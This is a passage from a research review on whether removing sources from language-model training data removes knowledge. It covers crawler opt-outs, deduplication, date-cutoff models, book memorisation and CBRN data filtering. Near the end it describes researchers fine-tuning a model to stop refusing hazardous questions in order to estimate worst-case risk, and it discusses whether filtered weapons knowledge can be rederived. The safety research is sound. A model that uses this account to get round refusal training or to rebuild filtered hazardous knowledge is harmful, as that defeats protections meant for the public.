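Each hidden fact in *Connecting the Dots* was only a city, a simple rule, or a single 0 or 1. A laboratory procedure may involve dozens of quantities, timings and conditions, and the order of the steps matters. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences that complex.

If a procedure has n missing details and a model gets each one right with probability p, the chance that it gets them all right is pⁿ. With 20 details, this is about 12% if p = 0.9 and about 1 in 27,000 if p = 0.6. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every detail must be right, and that nobody can check the work along the way. Real procedures often tolerate some errors, and testing can reveal others.

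The training data needed to teach a model unwritten reasoning also grows exponentially with the number of steps, according to Karmim and colleagues' summary of *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). Writing out the steps avoids much of this difficulty, but it can't supply evidence that the model never had. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% accuracy, a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, so even a very capable model can't do it reliably from ten.

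Many technical details, like the bias of a coin, have to be measured. General chemistry explains why a pottery glaze melts, but a potter may need dozens of test firings to find the cooling schedule that produces a particular crystal pattern. If no remaining text reports those firings or anything similar, a model can suggest a sensible schedule but can't determine whether it will work.

This is the best argument for O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a few documents. They contrast such knowledge with toxicity, a tendency a model can show without knowing anything precise. If they are right, a filter that removes those few documents also leaves little evidence for inferring the facts they contained.

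The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues doesn't establish how few documents carry the knowledge. Their stricter filter removed more than 8% of all pretraining documents, so it must have deleted much of the surrounding subject as well as direct statements of hazardous facts. Their models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and they leave tests of filtering at larger scales to future work. A small model's failure to answer is weak evidence that a much more capable one couldn't work out the answer.

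The argument for rederivation is that a model can work out removed facts using the general science and reasoning ability that developers keep because they make the model useful. A more capable model knows more of the relevant premises and combines them better. It may not have to start from first principles, since news reports and papers on related subjects can narrow the possibilities. On this view, a filter that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and only removing useful general knowledge would prevent this. Greenblatt's results give the argument some support, but they concern short chains of well-known facts.

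Which side is right probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Filtering does little to stop a model from reaching a conclusion that follows in a few steps from textbook material. It is more likely to keep measured details from a model, provided that it also removes the texts that restate them. A model without those details may still produce an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the same mechanism, the association of concepts, produces both correct inferences from new facts and invented ones. A user who can't test an answer may not be able to tell which kind it is.

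A capable model could also help someone design experiments to recover the missing details. Filtering would then have replaced an immediate answer with a research project. In laboratory work, that project could take months and require equipment and skilled people. In software, a model can often run its own tests and correct its mistakes within minutes, so filtering out a technical detail may give much less protection.

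## Models retrained without particular sources

Experiments with invented facts show that models can learn from restatements, but a developer who removes sources from real web data doesn't know how many restatements remain. Several teams have measured the effect of removing sources directly, by training models with and without them.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to refuse particular crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developer respects these refusals. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that refused any of the main AI crawlers as of January 2025. They applied the refusals retroactively because many sites began refusing AI crawlers only in 2023 or later. *Apertus* (2025) describes an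 open model whose developers filtered its data in the same way.

This is provenance filtering, and it removed 8% of the tokens. Fan and colleagues suspected that many smaller publishers made up for the loss of the large ones, so they also tested what would happen if all news publishers opted out. For this, they removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which cost roughly another 4% of the tokens. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version of the data:

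| Training data | Average score on ten general tests | Score on questions about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.5 | 28.9 |
| Without sites that refuse crawlers | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 | 27.3 |

Fan and colleagues call the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models the data compliance gap. It was close to zero on the general tests. The filtered model led by 0.3 points overall, but only because of one test, on working out what a pronoun refers to. It scored 0.3 points lower on average on the other nine. These tests mostly cover school subjects and common sense, which thousands of websites discuss, so they are a weak test of whether a model knows facts that only a few sites reported.

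Pinocchio, a set of factual questions, is more relevant because some of its questions concern political claims or facts that have changed over time, which newspapers often cover. Even the model trained without the news publishers did no worse on these. However, respecting the refusals lowered scores on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead models. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models resist false claims. Refusals may also make the remaining data less reliable. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

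Republication helps explain why removing the publishers had so little effect. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a 50-gram, a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens, with a page from the New York Times website. These made up 0.354% of the unfiltered collection and 0.267% of the filtered one. Since the filtered collection was about 8% smaller, the number of matching documents fell by roughly 30%. One surviving page reposted a Times report about a quantum computing laboratory, and another quoted at length from an opinion piece.

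Some matches come from text that the removed publisher had republished from another source. The medical news site Medical Xpress had republished a Stanford University press release that also appeared elsewhere. Matches with Medical Xpress fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. Searching for identical wording also misses every paraphrase and most summaries, so the 0.267% figure doesn't measure how many documents still carried facts from the Times.

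### Checking the small gaps

Fan and colleagues conclude that filtering makes a model lose some specific knowledge from the New York Times. They base this on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about Times articles. The three models scored 28.9%, 27.5% and 27.3%, while random guessing would score about 25%.

Gaps this small could easily arise by chance. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

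√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.28 × 0.72/1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.0 points if their errors are independent. The filtered models trailed by 1.4 and 1.6 points, less than one standard error. A gap would have to be about 4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

All three models answered the same questions, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compare models this way in *A Language Model from 1913*, using McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A gap of 1.4 points is a net difference of 14 questions, which would be significant only if there were no more than about 51 such questions. Two models that are mostly guessing would probably have far more than that out of 1,000.

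Fan and colleagues' other results also look like noise. When they restored all the removed pages for the last tenth of training, the model scored 26.9%, lower than without them. The filtered model scored 30.2% after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, higher than the unfiltered model had after 100 billion. When they restored news pages at the end of that longer training, the model scored 30.1%.

This result doesn't establish that news articles are replaceable, because the models may have been too small to learn such details from any source. GPT-4o scored 89.8% on the same questions without being shown the articles, and DeepSeek-R1, which had written the questions, scored 91.7%. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these models learned the answers from the Times or from other texts, and they may also have got some right by eliminating implausible options. Still, a large model's score could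 fall much further, so repeating the experiment with one might show a real gap.

The evidence for verbatim memorisation is a little stronger because it comes from up to 12,800 articles. Fan and colleagues gave the models the opening of each article and measured the longest stretch of the continuation that matched the original. The filtered model's longest matches were about 8% shorter on average.

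Their medical results point to a possible loss of specialised knowledge. They took models trained on filtered data and restored particular groups of sites only in the final phase of training. After 100 billion tokens in total, adding medical sites did not improve the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers (57.4% without them and 57.0% with them). After 1.7 trillion tokens, adding these sites raised the PubMedQA score from 61.4% to 63.0% and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%.

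If the test used PubMedQA's usual set of 500 questions, the gain is eight more correct answers, again within sampling error. The improvement on both tests makes a real effect more plausible, but Fan and colleagues also say the gap across Pinocchio as a whole is less prominent with longer training. PubMedQA in its standard form also gives the model most of the relevant abstract, so a better score could come from reading medical prose more accurately rather than from knowing more medicine.

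The experiment removed and restored primary sources and derivative texts together, so the result doesn't show that research papers in particular are hard to replace. The restored sites included BioMed Central and JAMA Network, which publish research, and WebMD, Healthline and Medical News Today, which explain it to the public. There were also about 10 billion tokens of medical text, compared with 1 billion of news and 1.4 billion of mathematics and science, so the medical sites had the best chance of making a measurable difference.

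### Copies that exact matching misses

A developer can try to remove every copy of a text from training data, whichever website it came from, by searching for its wording. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and if it produced the next 25 exactly, they added the 50-token passage to that model's removal list. The list for the 1.6-billion-parameter model had 151,598 passages. They then deleted every exact occurrence of the listed passages and trained a new model from scratch.

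The retrained models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the training data for every completed passage they looked up.

The filter missed these copies because of how it defined a match. It deleted any stretch of text that shared at least one n-gram, a run of n tokens, with a listed passage. When n is 50, all 50 tokens of a passage have to match, so a copy with a different date or an extra comma stays in the data. The filter also misses fragments. If one page quotes the first 30 tokens of a passage and another quotes the last 30, neither contains all 50, so both pages stay, and a model trained on them may be able to join the fragments.

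A smaller n catches more of these copies but deletes more unrelated text. If a copy differs from a passage of L tokens only by having some tokens replaced, the filter can miss it only if at least L/n of them (rounded down) are different. For 50-token passages, this gives:

| n | Fewest replaced tokens for the filter to miss a copy | Training text deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.6% |
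| 10 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 10 | 31% |

With n set to 5, the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages, but the filter had deleted nearly a third of the training data. Much of that text probably shared only a common phrase with the passages.

Liu and colleagues started from passages that a model had already memorised, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary prose. Memorised passages tend to have many copies. Examples include plant descriptions in a standard format, citations generated by a study-guide site and the opening lines of genealogy pages. The passages that remained after the strictest filtering were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model creatively reconstructing a passage without near-copies or an obvious pattern to follow.

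Developers who evaluate unlearning by comparison with a retrained model are likely to face the same problem. Liu and colleagues retrained models without any exact copy of the deleted passages, and the models could still produce some of them.

### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

Removing publishers' material had a larger effect in Norwegian than Fan and colleagues found in English. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) came from a project led by the National Library of Norway, which the government had asked for evidence on whether to compensate authors. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two collections. The smaller had 40 billion words of web text, computer code, and public-domain and openly licensed material. The larger added books and newspapers controlled by publishers, plus extra foreign-language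 text to keep the balance of languages the same, for a total of 82 billion words.

De la Rosa and colleagues tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, from answering factual questions to translation and correcting grammar. The model trained on the larger collection scored 6.73% higher on average. They also continued training the smaller-collection model on selected parts of the copyrighted material. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

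Some of the improvement may come from the 10,000 additional training steps. De la Rosa and colleagues compared these models with the original model, and none of the 17 models they trained had the same number of extra steps on freely available text. The extra steps can't explain all of the improvement, because the model trained on fiction had them too and got worse. The tasks measured command of Norwegian as well as knowledge, so the gains from newspapers don't show how many facts the smaller collection lacked. The fiction result also doesn't show that other texts can replace novels, because the tasks didn't ask about the novels' plots.

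Newspapers may still be harder to replace in Norwegian than in English. The copyrighted newspapers contained 9 billion words, compared with 40 billion in the base collection, whereas the news sites that Fan and colleagues removed held about 4% of the tokens in their training data. Norwegian also has fewer other texts that could repeat what the newspapers reported.

The advantage of the copyrighted material nearly disappeared when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which another company had already trained mainly on English. The model without the copyrighted material ranked higher on world knowledge than the model with it. One explanation is that any additional text makes less difference to a model that has already trained on a great deal. Another is that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar material, in which case the researchers had not really removed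 it.

Removing a source also leaves less training text, which could itself lower accuracy. In their Persian experiment, Oji and colleagues also deleted a similar amount of random text, and accuracy barely changed. The drop in their main experiment therefore came from losing evidence for the facts rather than from having less text. A similar control would have made the Norwegian results easier to interpret.

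### Models that stop at a date

A cutoff date removes both primary sources and derivative texts. If a developer trains a model only on text from before 1931, the data should contain neither the first reports of later events nor anything people wrote about them afterwards. Models trained this way come closest to testing complete removal.

Training a model only on texts from before a cutoff date seems to keep out most knowledge of later events. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several similar models on 1,744 historical events, describing each event and asking what it was and when it happened. The largest model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, added at least one correct detail for 53.3% of the events before its cutoff but only 0.9% of those after it, or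 about nine events out of 1,025. When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, talkie succeeded on 34.5% of the earlier events and 0.0% of the later ones.

The low rate after the cutoff partly reflects how little these models can recall in general. Before conversational training, talkie scored 8.8% on earlier events and 0.3% on later ones by the more lenient measure. The training raised both figures, so the 0.3% may have understated what the model had already learned about later events. The training may also have introduced some later knowledge, since it included feedback from one modern model and conversations with another.

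In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) attribute leaks in the original training data mainly to modern documents with the wrong date in their catalogue records and old documents with introductions or footnotes that editors added later. A modern introduction to an old novel is a derivative text in the same file as its primary source, so a filter that uses only the novel's original date lets both through.

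Levine and colleagues had already filtered the data for wording that was out of place before 1931. Talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some New Deal laws, though it got some of their dates wrong. It could also give some details of the Second World War and the later division of Germany. Widely discussed events are the most likely to leak through a filter because missing even a very small share of the documents about them can leave many mentions in the data, as in the earlier calculation for puffins.

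Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to long-running series whose later volumes the filter had dated to the year the series began. Information that Czechoslovakia had become a republic in 1918 probably reached TypewriterLM through a volume in a series on American mineral resources, which began in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 probably reached an early version of the model through a journal of the US House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789. A developer looking for texts about Czechoslovakia would probably not think of a report on minerals.

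Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, combined several checks to build a collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Thirteen scans came from a digital library's lending collection, which holds modern editions still in copyright. Catalogue dates identified none of them, but Kocur found them by checking where the files came from. Searches for later words, such as "gestapo", and for later years caught other documents but also produced false alarms, such as a 1908 text about a loan to be repaid by 1968.

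Some later text remained even after these checks. One library classified translations by the period of the original work, so modern translations of old books had passed as old texts. Kocur estimates that text from after 1918 made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final collection. The largest model trained on it still predicted vocabulary from after 1918 much less well than vocabulary of the period, a difference that modern Polish models did not show. Together, the dates and the content searches removed nearly all of the later text, which neither would have done alone.

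### Which knowledge other texts can replace

The main facts about widely reported events are the clearest example of replaceable knowledge, because many other texts repeat them. Fan and colleagues' results on current affairs are consistent with this, although their models were small. Results from the date-limited models suggest that removing knowledge of a famous event requires deleting almost everything written about it.

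Obscure facts are probably harder to find in other sources. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a revision of the SimpleQA test. Its developers dropped every question whose reference page came from a publisher that had opted out of AI training, which cut the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855. They note that the answers to some niche questions may appear on very few websites. The cut suggests that opt-outs could affect many obscure facts, but it doesn't measure what a model would lose, because an answer can also appear on pages that the test doesn't cite.

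The supply of substitutes also depends on the language, and a small source can matter a lot when few others cover the same subjects. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports that removing Wikipedia from a collection of Pashto text roughly halved a model's score at recognising the names of people, places and organisations, from about 20% to 10.3%, even though Wikipedia supplied only 0.7% of the documents. The training was brief and the test draws on Wikipedia, so this result probably overstates the effect on knowledge in general.

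Researchers need to know which facts other documents repeat to measure replaceability directly. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between facts that a model learns from a single Wikipedia article and those it could also infer from the most closely related article or from shared knowledge. The same distinction would be useful for research papers, since other writers seldom repeat a paper's methods and measurements as fully as its main finding.

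Specialised research is probably harder to replace with other texts, but the retraining experiments provide little direct evidence for this. The medical gains were small, and the restored sites included many popular explanations. A better test would be to remove a set of research papers from the training data, keep the press reports and reviews, and ask a large model separately about the main findings and about details that appeared only in the papers.

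## What deployed models know about books and paywalled work

Retraining experiments require access to the training data, and the companies behind the most widely used models keep theirs secret, so outsiders can only question the finished model and compare its answers with the texts they can find. This may show that a model contains information about a book, but it rarely shows whether that information came from the book or from people writing about it.

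As in the *Jane Eyre* example, the kind of knowledge a model has gives some indication of whether it trained on the book itself. A model that can reproduce page after page of ordinary prose has almost certainly trained on a copy, but a correct plot summary could come from either the book or other texts about it.

### Guessing a missing name

Chang and colleagues designed a test in 2023 that later researchers have reused. They chose 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020 and took 100 short passages from each. Every passage contained only one name, that of a character. They removed the name and asked GPT-4 and the model then behind ChatGPT to supply it. One of the researchers tried the same task without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

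GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% of those from the first *Harry Potter* novel and 49% of those from *Jane Eyre*. It did far worse on most books. It averaged 24.4% on novels from before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

In one case, Chang and colleagues could check the test against known training data. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13%. Its training data included a collection that the collection's creators described as free books by unpublished authors. The researchers searched the collection and found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which had first appeared on a fan fiction site.

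But a right answer doesn't always require having read the book. In one *Fifty Shades* passage, the narrator is about to interview a man and is annoyed with someone for telling her nothing about him. GPT-4 correctly identified this person as Kate. Someone who had only read a plot summary might know that the narrator is standing in for her flatmate Kate, and could give the same answer.

Chang and colleagues searched for ten-word strings from each book and counted the results to see whether the scores followed the amount of matching text on the web. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later books, most of which are still in copyright. Squared, these figures mean that one ranking accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other for the older books and 14% for the newer ones. Chang and colleagues attribute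 the weaker relationship partly to there being fewer copies of newer books. Many of the newer books also scored close to zero, which left little variation to explain.

The searches also found wording from copyrighted books on review and study sites. The Internet Archive had the most matches, 337, but Goodreads had 234, Course Hero 197, Quizlet 181, LitCharts 148 and Amazon 109. The last five account for almost half of the matches on the ten most common sites. The researchers picked the strings at random rather than choosing famous lines, so a surprising amount of ordinary prose must be available as quotations. A model could therefore have learned some of the test passages without training on a complete copy of any of the books.

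Like Fan and colleagues' search for copied articles, these searches missed most summaries, so the correlations are little help in judging how much the models learned from summaries. In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to guess a book's year of publication from a 250-word passage. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.6 years for the books it knew best and 14.5 years for those it knew least. Chang and colleagues point out that it may have recognised the famous books and recalled their dates, which it could have learned from other texts, such as an encyclopedia.

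### Summaries written from memory

Plot summaries test the kind of knowledge that derivative texts preserve well. *Attention Flows* had nine models summarise 150 novels, sometimes with the full text and sometimes with only the title and author. Another model then matched each sentence of the summaries to the chapters it described. The averages for the nine models, alongside the figures for Wikipedia's summaries, were:

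| | Wikipedia | Model with full text | Model with title and author only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 990 | 763 | 477 |
| Chapters not covered | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Sentences matching no chapter | 9% | 5% | 23% |

Without the text, the models left out more of the story and made more statements that matched nothing in it. Some of the unmatched statements were harmless background, such as the year a novel is set, and the matching was imperfect. But many of the unmatched statements from the smaller models were made up.

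Larger models did much better. Across summaries written with and without the text, 6% of GPT 5.4's sentences matched no chapter, compared with 27% for Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. Half of GPT 5.4's summaries were written from memory, so the average for those was at most about 12%.

For each of their 25 classics, Fu and colleagues compared five summaries written from memory with five written from the text, in all 25 possible pairs. A book gained a point each time the judging model preferred the summary from memory and lost one each time it preferred the other. Many books scored below −20. A few scored well above zero, including *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the summaries, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* in some combinations of writer and judge.

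These exceptions are weak evidence of detailed memory. Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the full text were sometimes incomplete, which made it easier for the summaries from memory to look better. The judges were also told to choose the more complete summary, not the more accurate one, so they could have favored summaries with invented events. When the researchers read samples for four of the books that were exceptions, they generally agreed with the judges.

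The errors Coronado-Blázquez reports show more clearly what models retain about a book. GPT-4o-mini's summary of *Catch-22* covered the main plot, most of the important characters and the ending, but left out Snowden, the airman whose death explains much of the hero's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kept the controlled society and the outsider's rebellion in *Brave New World* but invented a marriage and a new ending. Over 50 books, Gemini 2.0 averaged 7.9 out of 10, GPT-4o-mini averaged 7.5, and the two weakest models averaged 5.9. These grades are probably generous, since one judge gave an average of 8.8 and the two strictest gave 5.4.

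A version of DeepSeek-R1 produced an inaccurate summary of the novel *The Man in the High Castle*. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the summary to the television series. If that is right, the model had learned the adaptation better than the novel. But the summary also included an amateur scientist with a time machine and got most of the main characters wrong, so much of it may be fabricated.

A model with a good grasp of a novel's plot and a poor grasp of its details did not necessarily learn from summaries, because training on the full text can leave much the same gaps. The novels in *Attention Flows* and the 25 classics that Fu and colleagues used are all free online, so the models had very probably trained on the full texts. They still left out many chapters when working from memory.

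### Popularity as a confounder

Popular books have more copies on the web, and people also write more about them. *Moby Dick* appears in full on many sites, and it also has study guides, essays and pages of quotations. If models know popular books better, the cause could be the copies or the writing about them. Popularity is a confounder here because it increases both.

A simple model shows why observation can't separate them. Let S be a model's score on a book, C the number of copies in the training data and D the number of derivative texts without the full wording. Suppose each copy adds β to the score and each of the other texts adds γ:

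S = βC + γD

If both numbers are proportional to popularity P, so that C = cP and D = dP, then

S = (βc + γd)P

We can estimate only the sum in brackets from data on scores and popularity. Attributing the whole sum to copies fits the data exactly as well as attributing it all to commentary. Testing more books helps only if some have unusually many or unusually few copies for their amount of commentary.

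Real books don't follow such exact proportions. Researchers seldom know C or D for a commercial model, and the usual substitutes measure a mixture of the two. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a Llama model could reproduce 32 books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works. The results had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of Goodreads ratings, which they treat as a sign of how many copies exist online. The ratings could equally well reflect how many people have reviewed, quoted or explained a book, and Goodreads itself hosts many of those reviews and quotations.

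The type of question can reduce the problem, because commentary probably helps a model little in reproducing long passages but a lot in recounting the plot. Coronado-Blázquez found no clear difference between the grades for summaries of older and newer books, whereas *Speak, Memory* found that GPT-4 was much better at supplying names from older books. Knowledge of a plot may therefore depend less on freely available copies than knowledge of the wording does. But the two tests used different models, and all 50 books in the summary test were famous.

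### Books with and without a pirated copy

Separating the two causes requires a factor that changes the number of copies without changing how much people write about a book. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) looked for such a factor in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that one programmer assembled for training language models. Its coverage varied sharply by year of publication. Almost 14% of the books were published in 2013 and 2014, probably because the pirate library that supplied them was especially active around then.

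Jia and Nagaraj gave the missing-name test to six models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. A direct comparison would be unfair if the pirates had preferred popular books. They therefore used the year of publication as an instrument, something that affects whether a book is in the collection but should not otherwise affect the score. If Z is the share of Books3 from a book's year of publication, B is 1 for books in the collection and 0 for the rest, and S is the score, the basic estimate of the effect is

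effect = Cov(S, Z) / Cov(B, Z)

The top line measures how much scores rise in the years that Books3 covers well, and the bottom line measures how much a book's chance of being in the collection rises in those years. Jia and Nagaraj also used Goodreads reviews and ratings to adjust for popularity.

A book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3, or 23% and 21% of their average scores. The gain was 8.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 7.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 6.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8-billion-parameter Llama showed no detectable effect, although Meta trained its Llama models on Books3. Evidently, a small model can be trained on a book without showing any sign of it on this test.

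The effect was larger for less popular books, which Jia and Nagaraj attribute to their having fewer substitutes elsewhere in the training data. This is probably the best evidence from commercial models that other texts can make up for a missing copy. But the experiment can't distinguish the effect of reviews and summaries from that of full copies on other websites, so a popular novel absent from Books3 may still have been in the training data.

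The method has other weaknesses. Jia and Nagaraj wrote the questions from the full text of each book, which they got from LibGen, another pirate library. The books outside Books3 were therefore also available in pirated form, and if a developer trained on LibGen too, the comparison would understate what a full copy adds. Recent books had also had less time to attract commentary, and any published after a model's training data was collected could not be in it in any form. But scores were also lower for books from before 2011, which neither problem with recent books would explain.

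The average scores were about 11% to 15%, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored much lower. These scores don't measure how much the models had learned about each book. Unlike Chang and colleagues, Jia and Nagaraj also removed the names of places and organisations, and 71% of their books were non-fiction. General knowledge would sometimes be enough to name the city in a passage from a history book.

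In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to their description of the results as improvements in "performance". He accepts that the test detects exposure to the books, but argues that it measures recall of particular passages and provides almost no evidence about whether pirated books make a model better at summarising, translating or reasoning. The same limitation applies here, since the test favours small details that derivative texts tend to lose. GPT-4o's 2.3-point gain could be consistent with little or no improvement in its knowledge of the plots.

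### What open models hold word for word

Researchers can examine open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, more closely than commercial ones. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 such models on 200 books from Books3 and measured how much of each book a model could reproduce in short exact passages. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce effectively all of *1984*, about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Commentary could not supply that much of a novel's prose, so the model must have learned it mainly from copies.

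Such books were exceptions. Most of the 200 books were below 2%, and the novel *Sandman Slim*, whose author was suing Meta over its use of books, was below 0.4%. Llama 3.1 70B had trained on Books3, so a model's inability to recite a book is poor evidence that the book wasn't in its training data. The proportion also depends on the test. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it was about 12.5% in the main test and nearly 80% in a more sensitive one.

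Quotations explain some of the memorised text. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Even models that had memorised little else of the book could reproduce them. To remove the wording of *Harry Potter* from a model, as researchers wanted to do in an early unlearning experiment, a developer would have to deal with such quotations as well as complete copies.

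Microsoft's Phi 4 is the closest example of a model trained without copies of the books, because it did not train on whole in-copyright books. The researchers tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only four small parts, all of them well-known quotations. One came from the King James Bible and another from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, so Coates's book is not the primary source for either.

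Phi 4 was also one of the six models that wrote summaries for Coronado-Blázquez. He doesn't state its average grade in the text, but he names the two best models and the two worst, so it must have been between 5.9 and 7.5. Phi 4 therefore did at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on Books3. Of the 50 books, 27 came out after 1928 and are mostly still in copyright. If Phi 4's training data really contained no full copies of these, it must have learned their plots from what other people wrote about them.

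The comparison is flawed because Phi 4 has nearly twice as many parameters as that Llama model, and its grade averages the newer books with 23 older ones whose full text could have been in its training data. A separate grade for the 27 newer books would be much more informative. Still, the two results together fit the prediction that a model trained without the books can describe their plots but not reproduce their text.

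### Paywalled chapters

A paywall doesn't show whether a model has trained on a work, partly because publishers sell access to developers. Jia and Nagaraj cite reports that Taylor & Francis licensed more than 3,000 academic journals for about $10 million, and that Wiley received about $23 million for one-time access to previously published work. A model that can describe the methods section of a paywalled paper may have trained on a legal copy, a pirated copy, or someone else's description of it.

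Researchers have also tested OpenAI's models on books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books that puts some of its material online for free and charges for the rest. The researchers included the publisher's founder and declared this interest. They measured how well each model recognised passages from the books, on a scale where 50% is chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 64% on the free material and 54% on the paywalled material. GPT-4o recognised the paywalled material better than the free material.

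The researchers infer that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled books. Quotations alone are unlikely to explain why the model recognized the paywalled text, since more people can read and quote the free chapters. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff, recognized little of either the paywalled or the free text. The researchers suggest that it may have been too small to remember the text, so its result is weak evidence of what it trained on.

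They suspect that the books came from LibGen, which held every title they tested. If so, excluding the publisher's website would not have kept the text out of the training data, just as excluding newspapers' websites did not keep out reposted articles. A developer would also have had to remove the pirated copies.

Even then, the model might lose little of what the books teach. O'Reilly's books largely explain programming languages and software tools, which official documentation, tutorials and forum answers also cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored near chance at recognizing the wording of the paywalled passages, but it could have learned many of the same commands and techniques elsewhere.

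## Hazardous knowledge filtered out before training

Developers who want to keep knowledge about weapons out of a model mostly use content filtering, because they need to remove derivative texts as well as primary sources. They often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN.

Two AI companies have published results on their own models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, described a filtered model from OpenAI, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described an experiment at Anthropic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed collections of specialist papers from the training data of smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and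 Radford removed medical text. Together with O'Brien and colleagues, these teams removed very different things:

| Experiment | Largest model | What the developers removed | What they left | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Text caught by a CBRN filter, and about half of several biology datasets | The other half, and any biology in the general text | A different model |
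| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Every document with at least two terms from a list | Documents with fewer of the terms | The same model, unfiltered |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents that a classifier scored as harmful | Documents with lower scores | The same model, unfiltered |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion parameters | Collections of specialist papers and code | All the general web text | The same model, unfiltered |
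| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical documents, or only the medical words in them | Everything else, including general biology | The same model, unfiltered |

### Removing half of the biology data

OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model in 2025. Before training it, the company filtered the data with a CBRN filter built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for its o4-mini model. The two models did about equally well on general science and mathematics tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing hazardous questions, as they had with gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the scores. But the biology results for gpt-oss were "not off trend".

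We would expect this if the knowledge is redundant. In the earlier puffin example, deleting a random half of the documents still left about 30 that stated the number. Much of biology appears in papers, textbooks, lecture notes and answers to students' questions, so training data without half of these texts can still contain most of the facts many times. OpenAI may also have removed less than half of the biology data. Wallace and colleagues write in one place that gpt-oss had half as much biology data, but elsewhere that only "several" datasets shrank.

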